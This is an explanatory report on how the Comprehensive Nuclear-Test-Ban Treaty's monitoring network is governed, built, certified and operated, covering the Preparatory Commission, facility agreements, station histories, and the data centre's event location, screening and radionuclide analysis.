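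Russia had wanted a network that started from a practical minimum and could add new methods over time. Many non-aligned states came to support this, but Britain, France and the United States opposed it as an open-ended commitment. The treaty commits its parties to study further technologies, such as satellites and electromagnetic-pulse monitoring. Adding one, or dropping one of the existing four, requires a full amendment. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment at a special conference, with none voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

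Changes to the number of stations, or to a station's host, location or type, follow an easier procedure, provided that the states directly affected agree:

1. A party sends its proposal to the head of the organization, the Director-General, who has up to 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and normally takes effect as soon as the Director-General announces it.
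4. If a party does object, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

An uncontested change would take about eight months at most. But Article VII, which contains both procedures, applies only after the treaty enters into force. Until then there is no Executive Council to recommend a change and no conference to settle an objection. The treaty also allows temporary substitutes for a year at a time when a station breaks down, but these also need the Council's approval.

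The lists leave a little room for change in the meantime. Saudi Arabia's primary station has no fixed site, the coordinates for Bulawayo in Zimbabwe are still "to be advised", and a note allows Turkey to relocate its array to Keskin. Some primary stations may begin with a single set of instruments and become arrays later. But the two blank entries at India's place in the alphabet have no host, and filling them would require the formal procedure.

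## The legal basis for running a system without a treaty in force

By September 1996 governments had agreed on a list of stations, but the organization that would run them could not exist until the treaty entered into force. The signatories therefore met in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and adopted a resolution creating an interim body, the Preparatory Commission.

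A treaty needs ratification, which in many countries means a vote in parliament, but the resolution creating the Commission took effect as soon as the signatories adopted it. The resolution did not change the treaty's status. Every state that signs the treaty joins the Commission automatically, so China and the United States are full members although neither has ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed, are not members.

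### What the signatories created

CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gives the Commission "standing as an international organization" and the authority to make agreements. It can therefore buy equipment and sign contracts with governments in its own name. All signatories share its annual costs on a scale adapted from the United Nations' own. The Commission appoints an Executive Secretary and sets up the Secretariat, whose staff must come from signatory states. The Secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, and by July 2025 it had 340 staff from 92 countries, according to CTBTO.

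The resolution has no expiry date. The Commission continues until the end of the first conference of the treaty's parties, where it is to hand over its assets, obligations and functions to the permanent organization. That conference cannot meet before the treaty enters into force, so the Commission can continue indefinitely as long as its members keep funding it.

### From "as necessary" to every day

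The Commission must ensure that the verification system can work from the day the treaty enters into force. It therefore oversees the development and testing of the network and the data centre, and their "provisional operation as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. The resolution does not define "necessary". In practice, the members decide what is necessary when they approve budgets and programmes of work.

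They have read the phrase broadly, and there are good practical reasons to do so. Entry into force would follow the last ratification by 180 days, far too little time to start up hundreds of idle stations. A short trial also cannot show how a station performs over several winters, or how often its pumps and power supply fail. The xenon equipment also needs long records because civilian nuclear plants release the same gas, and analysts have to know the usual level at a station before they can recognize an unusual one.

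The wording of the resolution also supports this reading, since its drafters clearly expected data to flow before entry into force. The resolution allowed the Commission to pay for operating and maintaining stations as well as building them. It also told the Commission to take over GSETT-3, the seismic trial then running from Arlington, and to move from it to the new network without interruption.

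It is less clear whether they expected this to last for decades. Sabine Bauer, a Commission official, has described the long delay as unforeseen. But Rebecca Johnson, who attended the Commission's first session and later wrote UNIDIR's history of the talks, reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (1996) that many people there already thought India's refusal made early entry into force unlikely, and that several delegates wondered what the hurry was.

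### How the Commission decides

A plenary of all the signatories makes the decisions. Two working groups, also open to the signatories, prepare them. Working Group A deals with budgets, administration and legal matters, and Working Group B with verification. A CTBTO document from 1997, for example, records that the Commission had set aside $6 million to buy and install seismic stations, and that Working Group B had to propose a plan for spending it that would fill geographical gaps and build on existing facilities.

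Decisions "should be taken by consensus", but the resolution gives no state a veto. If consensus fails, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker an agreement. After that, questions of procedure require a simple majority, and questions of substance require two-thirds of the members present and voting. If members disagree about which kind of question it is, they treat it as one of substance.

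Governments still put great weight on consensus at the first session. They had three days, from 20 to 22 November 1996, to approve a start-up budget of about $3.5 million and appoint Wolfgang Hoffmann, whom nobody opposed, as Executive Secretary. Russia refused to agree to either until the members had also allocated the senior posts below him. Brazil and others objected that the leading powers had made these deals in private and now wanted everyone else to approve them. The South African chairman found a compromise that both sides grudgingly accepted, but Iran's delegation, which had no instructions to approve it, blocked it. With no time left, the delegates adjourned until March.

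Voting would probably have been a poor substitute even with more time, because a government outvoted on the budget by a two-thirds majority could still stop running its stations.

### What a host government agrees to

The resolution places few obligations on the Commission's members within their own territory, so the Commission negotiates a facility agreement with each host state. Britain's agreement, for instance, gave the Commission legal authority to establish or upgrade 11 stations on British territory, according to CTBTO's *United Kingdom seventh State signatory to have signed Facility Agreement* (1999).

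The standard terms are in a model text, CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement* (2022):

- **Access.** The Commission consults the host at least 14 days before a team arrives. The host may turn down individual team members and inspect the equipment they bring.
- **Property and tax.** Equipment enters the country free of customs duty, and the Commission pays no direct taxes. Anything intended for permanent installation becomes the host's property as soon as it enters the country.
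- **Operation.** The host runs and guards the station, reports faults with an estimate of how long repairs will take, and "shall transmit data" to the International Data Centre.
- **Disputes.** The two sides consult each other. If that fails, either of them may ask the Commission for advice and assistance.

A host with an agreement in force therefore has a legal duty to send data, even though the treaty does not yet impose one. The duty is hard to enforce because the model agreement provides for no court or arbitrator, and an unresolved dispute would go to the Commission, which is one of the two parties. The agreement lasts until the host concludes a new one with the permanent organization.

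By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed a facility agreement and 42 of the agreements were in force, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st signatory in March 2026. The 42 states with agreements in force host about 55% of all facilities, and the 38 states that have not signed one host about 39%, according to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*.

The United States, China, Germany, Japan and Brazil have no facility agreements, although the United States hosts more of the network than any other country. A missing agreement is a poor guide to a government's attitude, since Germany and Japan have ratified the treaty and Japan makes voluntary contributions to the network. Russia's agreement has been in force since 2006, and CTBTO still lists it as in force although Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the treaty. Israel has never ratified the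 treaty, but its facility agreement took effect in 2014. Sri Lanka signed its agreement in 2000 but has still not brought it into force.

Stations without a facility agreement usually operate under a less formal arrangement. In November 2002 only 23 host states had concluded a facility agreement, yet CTBTO (2008) counted legal arrangements of some kind for 309 of the 337 facilities, in 76 host states. At least 53 of those states must have relied on interim exchanges of letters, in which a government and the Commission agree on what work may go ahead. The Secretariat also pays for much of the daily work through contracts and similar arrangements with station operators. These now cover 170 certified stations and noble gas systems.

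When a host country has no agreement, the problems are mainly logistical. In 2025 the Secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Where no exemption applies, a replacement part may be held in customs or charged import tax before it reaches the station.

### What has to wait for entry into force

Several parts of the treaty depend on the Executive Council or the conference of the parties, neither of which can exist until the treaty enters into force. Only the Council can approve an on-site inspection, so the Commission cannot send a team to investigate a suspected test. It can write the inspectors' manual, buy their equipment and train them, and it chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. The stations' operating manuals remain drafts until the conference adopts them. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) would also let the Council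 and the conference each ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's permission.

The treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification is also on hold. It would let a party raise a suspicious event with another party, directly or through the organization, and parties should try this where possible before requesting an inspection. A government can already ask the same question through ordinary diplomacy, but the treaty gives it no right to an answer. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that this procedure has received far less attention than the monitoring network or inspections. Drafting it would cost little compared with building stations, and the 1996 resolution already lists it among the Commission's possible tasks.

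Hosts without a facility agreement have no treaty duty to send data either, and some have withheld it.

The American allegation against China ran into most of these limits. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large cavity to weaken the seismic waves. The Secretariat replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February a second American official put the event's magnitude at 2.75. The Secretariat then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of explosive yield that the network can identify, and the Secretariat could not determine their cause with confidence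 from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026). *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that the Norwegian institute NORSAR found the events in the data of only one station, in Kazakhstan, estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes, and could not exclude small earthquakes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, takes the allegation more seriously because an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity could produce such a double signal, but it also calls the evidence inconclusive.

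The Secretariat could take no further step. Even with the treaty in force, it would not have ruled on whether China had tested, because the Protocol leaves that judgement to the parties. But if the United States and China had both been parties, the United States could have used the formal procedure to seek an explanation from China, or asked the Executive Council to send inspectors to the area. Inspectors sent in 2026 would have arrived long after any xenon had decayed. An inspection would have been much more useful in the summer of 2020, and the existence of a procedure might have encouraged Washington to raise the matter then.

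### Do signatories already have obligations?

DiNanno accused China of violating "test ban commitments" and its voluntary moratorium on testing. Whether a test would also break international law depends largely on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. SWP considers China, Russia and the United States bound by this obligation.

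The rule stops applying to a signatory that has made clear it does not intend to become a party, and lawyers could argue over whether the Trump administration's refusal to seek ratification goes that far. For a state that has ratified, the rule applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and that is hard to argue after thirty years. A ban could also become binding on all states as customary law, if states generally refrained from testing because they believed the law required it. Carlson (2019) calls it disputable whether this has happened.

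Article 18 also supports the ban more strongly than it supports the monitoring network. A nuclear explosion would plainly undermine the purpose of a test-ban treaty, but it is much harder to argue that a late payment or a station that stops sending data would do so.

The signatories also disagree about how fully the system should operate in the meantime. In August 2026 Iran told Working Group B that the Secretariat should keep its activities, spending and institutional growth within its provisional mandate and not act as if the treaty were in force (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, *Iran Statement at 67th Working Group B of the CTBTO*, 2026). Iran also warned against treating the delay as normal. This is a serious concern, because signatories have less reason to press for ratification if they receive the data anyway. A paper from JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, raised a similar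 concern, noting that any signatory can use the data centre's products around the clock without conditions. Iran's own position is awkward, however, because it is one of the nine states whose ratification is missing, and in the same speech it asked for more training and wider access to data.

By contrast, the European Union, Japan and the United States have made contributions beyond their regular dues to improve the detection of xenon. The Secretariat wants every signatory to have a National Data Centre that can use the network's output now. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* includes the more ambitious option of provisional application, which Austria proposed in 1996, among its suggestions for the waiting period. Provisional application would bind the states that chose it, whereas provisional operation only keeps the equipment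 running.

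## How a station is built and certified

The treaty gives coordinates for nearly every station, but engineers still have to find nearby land or seabed where the instruments will work. According to *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015), the whole verification system was initially expected to take three years to prepare. Some stations have taken about a year to build, but one in Antarctica began sending data in 2026, nearly thirty years after negotiators fixed its coordinates.

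### From coordinates to a working station

Formally, the process starts with a facility agreement. According to Marty's *The IMS Infrasound Network* (2019), it was not unusual for a host to begin work before ratifying its agreement. More recently, the Secretariat has often needed the agreement first because legal or political problems were holding up most of the remaining stations.

The site survey comes next. The host proposes several sites and the Secretariat assesses them. Surveyors measure background vibration for a seismic station and wind for an infrasound station, and they model the shape of the seabed for underwater microphones (hydrophones). For a radionuclide station they study the weather, the natural radioactivity and any local source of man-made radioactivity. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) planned 55 surveys for that year, at an average cost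 of about $30,000 for an infrasound site and $50,000 for a radionuclide site.

A poor site is hard to make up for later. Infrasound stations work best in dense forest, which shelters them from the wind, as at the Cocos Islands station. The station on Tristan da Cunha stands on windy ground with no vegetation, and Marty attributes its very limited contribution to the network mostly to noise.

If there is no good site near the coordinates listed in the treaty, the station has to move. The treaty's procedure for relocating stations is not yet available, so the Preparatory Commission approves the changes. Most infrasound stations are within a few tenths of a degree of their listed position, but 11 have moved by more than 100 kilometres, two of them by about 1,500.

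A contractor, usually chosen through an international tender, then designs and builds the station while the Secretariat reviews the work, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. An infrasound station has at least four pressure sensors, spread over an area one to four kilometres across. Each sensor is connected to pipes with many inlets, which even out local gusts. A central building collects the readings and sends them to Vienna, usually by satellite. It also stores them in case the link fails.

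The finished station runs on trial, typically for six months to a year, before the Secretariat decides whether to certify it. A local institution then operates it under a contract with the CTBTO and is responsible for delivering enough usable data.

### What the Secretariat checks

Working Group B drew up minimum specifications for every type of station in April 1997. These are some of the main ones:

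| Type of station | What it must measure | Timing | Data to deliver over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion from 0.02 to 16 Hz, at least 40 samples a second | Accurate to 10 milliseconds | 98% |
| Hydrophone | Sound from 1 to 100 Hz, at least 240 samples a second | Accurate to 10 milliseconds | 98% |
| Infrasound | Pressure changes from 0.02 to 4 Hz, at least 10 samples a second | Accurate to 1 millisecond | 98% |
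| Radionuclide particles | Barium-140 at 10 to 30 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air | Report within 3 days | 95% |
| Noble gas | Xenon-133 at 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre of air | Report within 48 hours | 95% (a goal) |

A particle station must be able to detect barium at 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air, a concentration that produces less than one radioactive decay per cubic metre a day. The station therefore has to draw in 500 cubic metres an hour for 24 hours, which collects enough barium for roughly one decay every eight seconds.

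At a seismic station, the instrument's own noise must be at least 10 decibels below the quietest natural vibration at the site, which means it has at most a tenth of the power. The sensor's amplitude response must also be known to within 5%, because analysts use amplitude to estimate the size of an event.

*Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, prepares American stations for certification. Its engineers run each sensor beside one with a known response and compare the station's clock with a GPS signal. They monitor the complete station for gaps and faults, in some cases for at least three months, and then hold a mock inspection. They cut the power, restart the system and remove the GPS signal to see how well the station recovers. The Secretariat's team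 then visits and sends a list of problems, including any that the operator must fix before certification. PS47, in Nevada, was the first American station that Sandia took through this process.

The Secretariat also has to guard against tampering by the host government, which controls the stations on its territory and could try to replace their data if it planned a secret test. Each station therefore signs its data digitally with a private key that nobody knows, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data are unchanged. The signing equipment sits in protected housing, and detectors send an alert to Vienna if someone opens a vault or borehole. Commands sent to the station also need a digital signature.

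A digital signature cannot stop someone from making noise next to a sensor to drown out a real signal. Working Group B therefore wanted the data centre to check, for each event, whether every station likely to detect it had done so.

Herrington and colleagues found authentication difficult to implement correctly, partly because manufacturers and operators had no detailed specification to follow. By 2017 every infrasound station could sign its data, but the Secretariat was still defining the procedures for keeping data secure. Its official measure of data availability excluded unauthenticated data and so gave a poor picture of the network. It also used a second measure that included them. In certain cases, the Secretariat can certify a station that only "substantially" meets the specifications.

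### Under the sea at Crozet

The Crozet Islands are a French nature reserve in the southern Indian Ocean. Only ships can reach them, and the nearest port is almost 3,000 kilometres away, according to CTBTO's *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). The 1997 plan set aside $400,000 to survey the site, about three times as much as for any other station on the list.

Engineers installed the first hydrophones at the Crozet Islands in February and March 2000 (*Installation of new stations in the hydroacoustic monitoring network*). The station was then damaged during a repair, and several anchoring incidents followed. By 2012 the plan was to remove and replace all the equipment, both on shore and at sea (*Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands*, 2012). The United States had offered up to $25.5 million for the work in 2011 (CTBTO, *Large voluntary contribution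 by the United States*). In 1997 Working Group B had estimated that equipment and installation for the entire monitoring network would cost a little over $100 million.

The new station has three hydrophones north of Possession Island and three to the south, because the islands and the shallow plateau around them block sound. *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) gives the cable lengths as 46.7 and 55.8 kilometres. The hydrophones float about 500 metres below the surface, tethered to the seabed roughly a kilometre further down. Any repair would need another expedition, so the underwater equipment has to last at least 20 years without maintenance.

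In February 2016 the French supply ship *Marion Dufresne II* mapped the seabed. It returned in December with the shore team, who reached the island by helicopter on the 7th. The cable ship *Decisive*, which had loaded the underwater equipment on the US east coast, arrived via Cape Town on 20 December.

Although it was midsummer, storms came several times a week, with gusts of up to 150 kilometres an hour. CTBTO's *Completing the hydroacoustic network* describes how the crew floated each cable ashore on buoys, which a diver then detached so that the cable sank into place. The southern hydrophones were in position on 23 December and the northern ones about a week later. Staff in Vienna checked the incoming data and sent the ship daily reports.

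The station received provisional acceptance on 6 January 2017, and the Secretariat certified it on 19 June (CTBTO (2017)). The final installation at sea had taken less than three weeks, at the end of what Haralabus and colleagues call a "17 year saga".

### On land, in Germany and Antarctica

The first certified infrasound station, at Freyung in Germany, took twelve months to build from scratch, according to CTBTO's *First infrasound station to monitor compliance with CTBT is certified*. It received its certificate in 2001.

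A similar station at Davis, an Australian base in Antarctica, took two summers to build. In 2016–17 a crew put up a building, far from any road, to distribute power to the sensors. A helicopter carried in the foundations, the steel frame and a 925-kilogram excavator (Australian Antarctic Division's *Infrasound monitoring in the Vestfold Hills*). The following summer a team from Geoscience Australia, a government agency, installed seven sensors and laid power and fibre-optic cables. After six months of testing, the Secretariat certified the station in 2018 (Australian Antarctic Division's *Nuclear monitoring facility certified*).

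The United States installed its last station, at Palmer on the Antarctic Peninsula, in February 2026. The team travelled on a 24-metre sailing vessel and lived aboard for 20 days while working on shore, according to CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*. They carried the equipment, including more than 700 kilograms of batteries, to the four sensor sites by hand. The University of Alaska Fairbanks operates the station, which was still awaiting certification in April.

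Even in Antarctica, construction took weeks or months, and most of the long wait came before it began. In 2017 Marty had listed Palmer among five infrasound stations on hold because of unresolved land, security or political issues.

### From the first certificate to the 307th

The Secretariat certified its first facilities in 2000 and reached 300 in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. By the end of 2025 the total was 307, with 293 stations and 14 laboratories. The 2002 and 2003 figures follow from CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003*, and the 2015 figure is Oleson's estimate of 85%.

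| Date | Certified facilities (of 337) | Average added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 47 | |
| End of 2003 | 83 | 36 |
| April 2015 | About 286 | 18 |
| End of 2019 | 300 | 3 |
| End of 2025 | 307 | 1 |

Certification probably slowed sharply after 2006, which the average for 2003 to 2015 does not show. The Secretariat certified five to eight infrasound stations a year until 2006, when the total reached 37, and then only one or two a year.

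The totals also include stations that no longer work. In 2012 five of the six hydrophone stations counted as certified, including one in Chile that a tsunami had destroyed two years earlier.

The early work went quickly partly because the planners started with the easier sites. In 1997 Working Group B generally put off new stations in remote places and gave priority to existing ones that needed only an upgrade. Norway's seismic array near Karasjok, for example, had been running since 1987 as a joint research project with the United States, and was certified in November 2001 (CTBTO's *Monitoring stations in Norway and Austria certified*). For infrasound, the planners had little to upgrade, since only a few research stations existed in 1996.

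Marty gives two reasons for the slowdown after 2006. The remaining stations were the hardest to build, because of land, engineering or politics, and the Secretariat had to spend more of its time and money on keeping the finished ones running.

Getting permission to build stations seems to have been a bigger obstacle than engineering. The hydroacoustic network posed some of the hardest engineering problems, yet all 11 of its stations have been certified since 2017. At Crozet, France wanted the station and the United States was willing to pay, so the engineers could try again after the first one failed. At the end of 2025, 20 stations of other types had not been installed, and construction had started on only two of them. More money or better equipment would not help much where the host country will not allow construction or the site is too dangerous to visit.

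### Eight years' wait at Kunming

Lack of permission can also delay a station that is already built. When Lassina Zerbo became head of the Secretariat in August 2013, he made his first official visit to China, where he saw an infrasound station, IS16, under construction at Kunming in the south-west (The Astana Times' *New Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Chief Visits China, Seeks Treaty Ratification*). Until that year, no Chinese station had been connected to the data centre in Vienna. Several Chinese stations began sending data on 1 January 2014, and the CTBTO expected the Kunming station to be ready that year, according to Scoop's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

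The installation finished in January 2017. In conference slides that June, Marty (2017) still expected certification within the year, but it didn't come until 2025.

CTBTO's report for that year gives no reason for the delay. Nearby industry causes constant spikes in the station's data, which may have contributed. But stations across China were delayed. CTBTO's *2017: Four more IMS stations certified in China* records that the country received its first five certificates between December 2016 and December 2017. Kunming's was the sixth. Four Chinese auxiliary seismic stations are also installed but not certified. This suggests that the main cause was political or administrative, although China's closed borders during the pandemic could account for about three of the eight years.

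Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, handed over the Kunming certificate in Beijing in October 2025. At the same ceremony, he and a Chinese official launched the certification of two of the four seismic stations (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025)). Kunming brought the number of certified infrasound stations to 54, or 90% of the network. Marty had forecast in a slide presentation that the network would reach this level in 2019.

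## How the data centre turns signals into reports

Once a station is running, it sends its readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. In 2024 the centre's analysts listed 34,849 events, about 95 a day, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. Most events are earthquakes. The yearly total has stayed between 34,000 and 39,000 since 2009, except in 2011, when the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan and its aftershocks pushed it to almost 45,000. The centre locates these events and marks the ones that are clearly natural. It never declares an event a nuclear test, because that judgement belongs to the states.

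### From the station to Vienna

Each station sends its signed and time-stamped data over a closed network, the Global Communications Infrastructure, which has to deliver them within seconds. At many sites a small dish sends the data to a commercial satellite, which relays them to a ground hub with a land line to Vienna. Other sites use mobile or encrypted internet links. The network also carries raw data and finished reports to the signatories, and staff in Vienna increasingly use it to diagnose faulty stations remotely. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the causes of lost data include power cuts and rodents that eat the cables.

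In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day. Its contractor has to keep it available 99.5% of the time, but the CTBTO measured 96.6%, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance work at some stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%, which is a fair measure of the contractor's performance. The 96.6% figure is a better guide to how much data could reach Vienna.

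### Locating an event

A program first searches each station's data for signals. For seismic data, it compares the strength of the last few seconds with the average over a longer period, and records a detection when the ratio jumps. It also measures the signal's arrival time, size and direction. A second program then works out which detections at different stations came from the same event, and where it happened.

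A simplified example shows how arrival times give a location. Suppose three stations record the same tremor. Station B is 1,120 kilometres east of station A, and station C is 400 kilometres east and 1,760 kilometres north of A. The ground is flat, the tremor is at the surface, and its waves travel at 8 kilometres a second.

The program first guesses that the tremor began at a point 560 kilometres east and 800 kilometres north of A, almost equally far from all three stations. It subtracts the travel time to each station from the arrival time there to calculate when the tremor started. If the guess is right, all three start times are the same.

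| Station | Arrival | Travel time from first guess | Implied start | Travel time from final point | Implied start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:02:10 | 122 s | 12:00:08 | 130 s | 12:00:00 |
| B | 12:02:30 | 122 s | 12:00:28 | 150 s | 12:00:00 |
| C | 12:01:40 | 122 s | 11:59:38 | 100 s | 12:00:00 |

The first guess gives start times up to 50 seconds apart. The waves reached C too early and B too late for that guess, so the program moves the point towards C and away from B. All three start times agree at a point 400 kilometres east and 960 kilometres north of A.

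If someone reads the arrival at C one second late, the calculated location moves about 4 kilometres south. Three stations are just enough for three unknowns (two coordinates and a start time), so nothing in the result would reveal the mistake. A fourth station would provide a check or allow an estimate of depth as well. The real programs use the direction of each signal as well as travel times for a round, layered Earth. They draw an ellipse around each location to show how uncertain it is.

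### From automatic lists to the reviewed bulletin

The data centre publishes three automatic lists before an analyst looks at anything. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* gives this timetable:

| List | Ready within | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | Adds infrasound, and auxiliary seismic data that the centre requests for events on the first list |
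| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | Adds late arrivals |

The software produces these lists quickly, but they are unreliable. Analysts check every event on the third list, correct the locations and reject events that are not real. Sometimes the software has merged two events into one or split one event into two. The analysts also look for events that the software missed. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023) reports that these missed events make up about 20% of all the events that analysts save.

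An event enters the final list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, only if at least three primary stations recorded it and the measurements together carry enough weight. This rule keeps the work manageable, because the number of events rises steeply as their size falls, but it also leaves out some real events. If NORSAR was right that only one station recorded the two small tremors behind the American allegation against China, neither could have qualified.

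The two days that CTBTO gives for producing the reviewed bulletin is the standard for a treaty in force. During provisional operation the target was ten days, according to Mialle, Brown and Arora (2019) in *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre*. In 2008 the bulletin took four to six days, according to CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, and the third automatic list took twelve hours. A government that wants to react to a suspected test on the same day therefore has to use the automatic lists or ask its own experts.

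### A better way to connect the signals

For more than twenty years, a program called Global Association has built the automatic lists. Much like the method NORSAR developed in 1989, it divides the Earth into a grid and looks for detections that could have come from each cell. This produces many overlapping candidates, and the program chooses between them using a large set of rules that are hard to tune.

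Its replacement, NET-VISA, is a Bayesian program, which means that it combines what experts already know with new evidence according to the rules of probability. It contains a model of how events lead to detections:

- how often events occur in each part of the world;
- how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance;
- how far measured arrival times and directions usually stray from the predicted ones;
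- how often each station reports a signal that belongs to no event.

NET-VISA then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. It proposes events, reassigns signals between them, adjusts their locations, and deletes any event that explains its signals no better than noise would. It also takes into account the stations that detected nothing. If an event should have been obvious at ten stations but only three detected it, NET-VISA treats it as less likely to be real.

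*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events in early tests than the older program, Global Association. Results were similar in daily operation from July 2018 to July 2019, when NET-VISA missed 14% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and Global Association missed 30%.

NET-VISA did much less to reduce false events. About 53% of the events on its list did not appear in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56% for Global Association. Some of these were real but too poorly recorded to qualify. Analysts will therefore have almost as many events to discard, though fewer missed events to find themselves. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) also found that some of the program's events break the centre's definition of an event, and that applying the definition lowers its performance by 5%.

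A more serious objection held up NET-VISA's adoption. The program takes account of where earthquakes have happened before, and a government might test in a place that has had none. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* described the program as unable to detect events in such places. NET-VISA's developers disagreed, because the model allows for an event anywhere on Earth. They showed that an unusual location reduces an event's score by only a small fraction when many stations have recorded the event. For North Korea's 2013 test, the penalty was about 13 points against a total score of more than 800. The same penalty would matter more for a weak explosion that only a few stations had detected.

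The idea for NET-VISA came out of a workshop in 2009. Analysts have used its list since January 2018, but only as a second source after finishing with the older program's list. In 2025 Working Group B agreed to make NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point. The approved version uses long-term statistics. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing them from five to ten years of data, whereas the earlier version relearned many of its settings every week from the previous 60 days.

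### Earthquake or explosion?

After the analysts finish, another program tries to identify natural events. One test is the event's depth, because nobody can set off an explosion hundreds of kilometres underground. For events at sea, the program checks the type of sound the hydroacoustic stations recorded. An explosion in the water and an earthquake below the seabed produce different signals. The stations also pick up icebergs, survey airguns and whale song.

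The most important seismic test compares two magnitudes. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, and the body-wave magnitude, *m*<sub>b</sub>, measures the fastest of them, the P-waves:

*m*<sub>b</sub> = log<sub>10</sub>(*A*/*T*) + *Q*

Here *A* is the size of the ground movement, *T* is the time one oscillation takes, and *Q* corrects for the distance and depth of the event. Because the scale is logarithmic, one extra unit means a movement ten times as large. A magnitude 4.0 explosion in hard rock, with no attempt to hide it, has a yield of roughly 250 to 400 tons of TNT.

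The surface-wave magnitude, *M*<sub>s</sub>, measures the size of slower waves that travel along the ground, with oscillations of around 20 seconds. An explosion pushes outward in a fraction of a second and puts much of its seismic energy into short, sharp P-waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault over a larger area and for longer, which creates stronger surface waves. For example, an explosion and an earthquake might both have a body-wave magnitude of 5.0 but surface-wave magnitudes of 3.9 and 4.9. The earthquake's surface waves would be ten times as large, which would strongly suggest a natural event.

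Small events often have surface waves too weak to measure. Villagrán and colleagues found that in a typical year the program sorts the reviewed events roughly as follows:

| Result | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Below magnitude 3.5, so the program does not test them | 35% |
| Natural | 32% |
| Too little data to decide | 19% |
| Tested, but not shown to be natural | 14% |

The centre removes only the events it identifies as natural and publishes the rest as the Standard Screened Event Bulletin. About 24,500 events a year remain, which CTBTO describes as potentially suspicious, although the program never tested about half of them. About 5,000 events a year, or 14 a day, went through the tests without proving to be natural, and nearly all of these are presumably ordinary earthquakes and mine blasts. Screening works much better for large events, removing 95% of those above magnitude 6 but only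 about 45% of those between 3.5 and 4.

The centre is deliberately cautious about screening out events. For events near a station, an explosion usually produces large P-waves and small S-waves, which shake the ground from side to side, while an earthquake usually does the reverse. The centre calculates the ratio of the two but does not use it for screening, because Working Group B decided that it increased the risk of removing a real explosion. Leaving thousands of earthquakes on the list creates extra work for governments, but this is less serious than removing a nuclear test, which would defeat the list's purpose.

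### Following radioactive traces

To show that an explosion was nuclear, the centre has to wait for the wind to carry radioactive particles or gas to a station. Collecting and measuring a sample then takes two or three days. An automatic report follows, and a version reviewed by experts is ready about three days after the sample was collected.

At a particle station, a detector measures the gamma rays coming from the filter and produces a spectrum, a graph of how many rays arrived at each energy. Every radioactive isotope produces peaks at its own energies, so the positions of the peaks show which isotopes are present and their heights show how much of each. Software then sorts the spectra into levels according to the number, type and relative amounts of isotopes, and unusual spectra trigger a search for the source of the isotopes.

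Xenon is harder to interpret because of the background from civilian plants, especially those that make medical isotopes. These plants irradiate uranium and then dissolve it to extract the product, which frees the xenon. Analysts try to tell the sources apart by comparing four forms of xenon that decay at different speeds (the "m" marks a form with extra energy in its nucleus):

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after a week |
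|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | 0.0003% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 11% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 40% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 67% |

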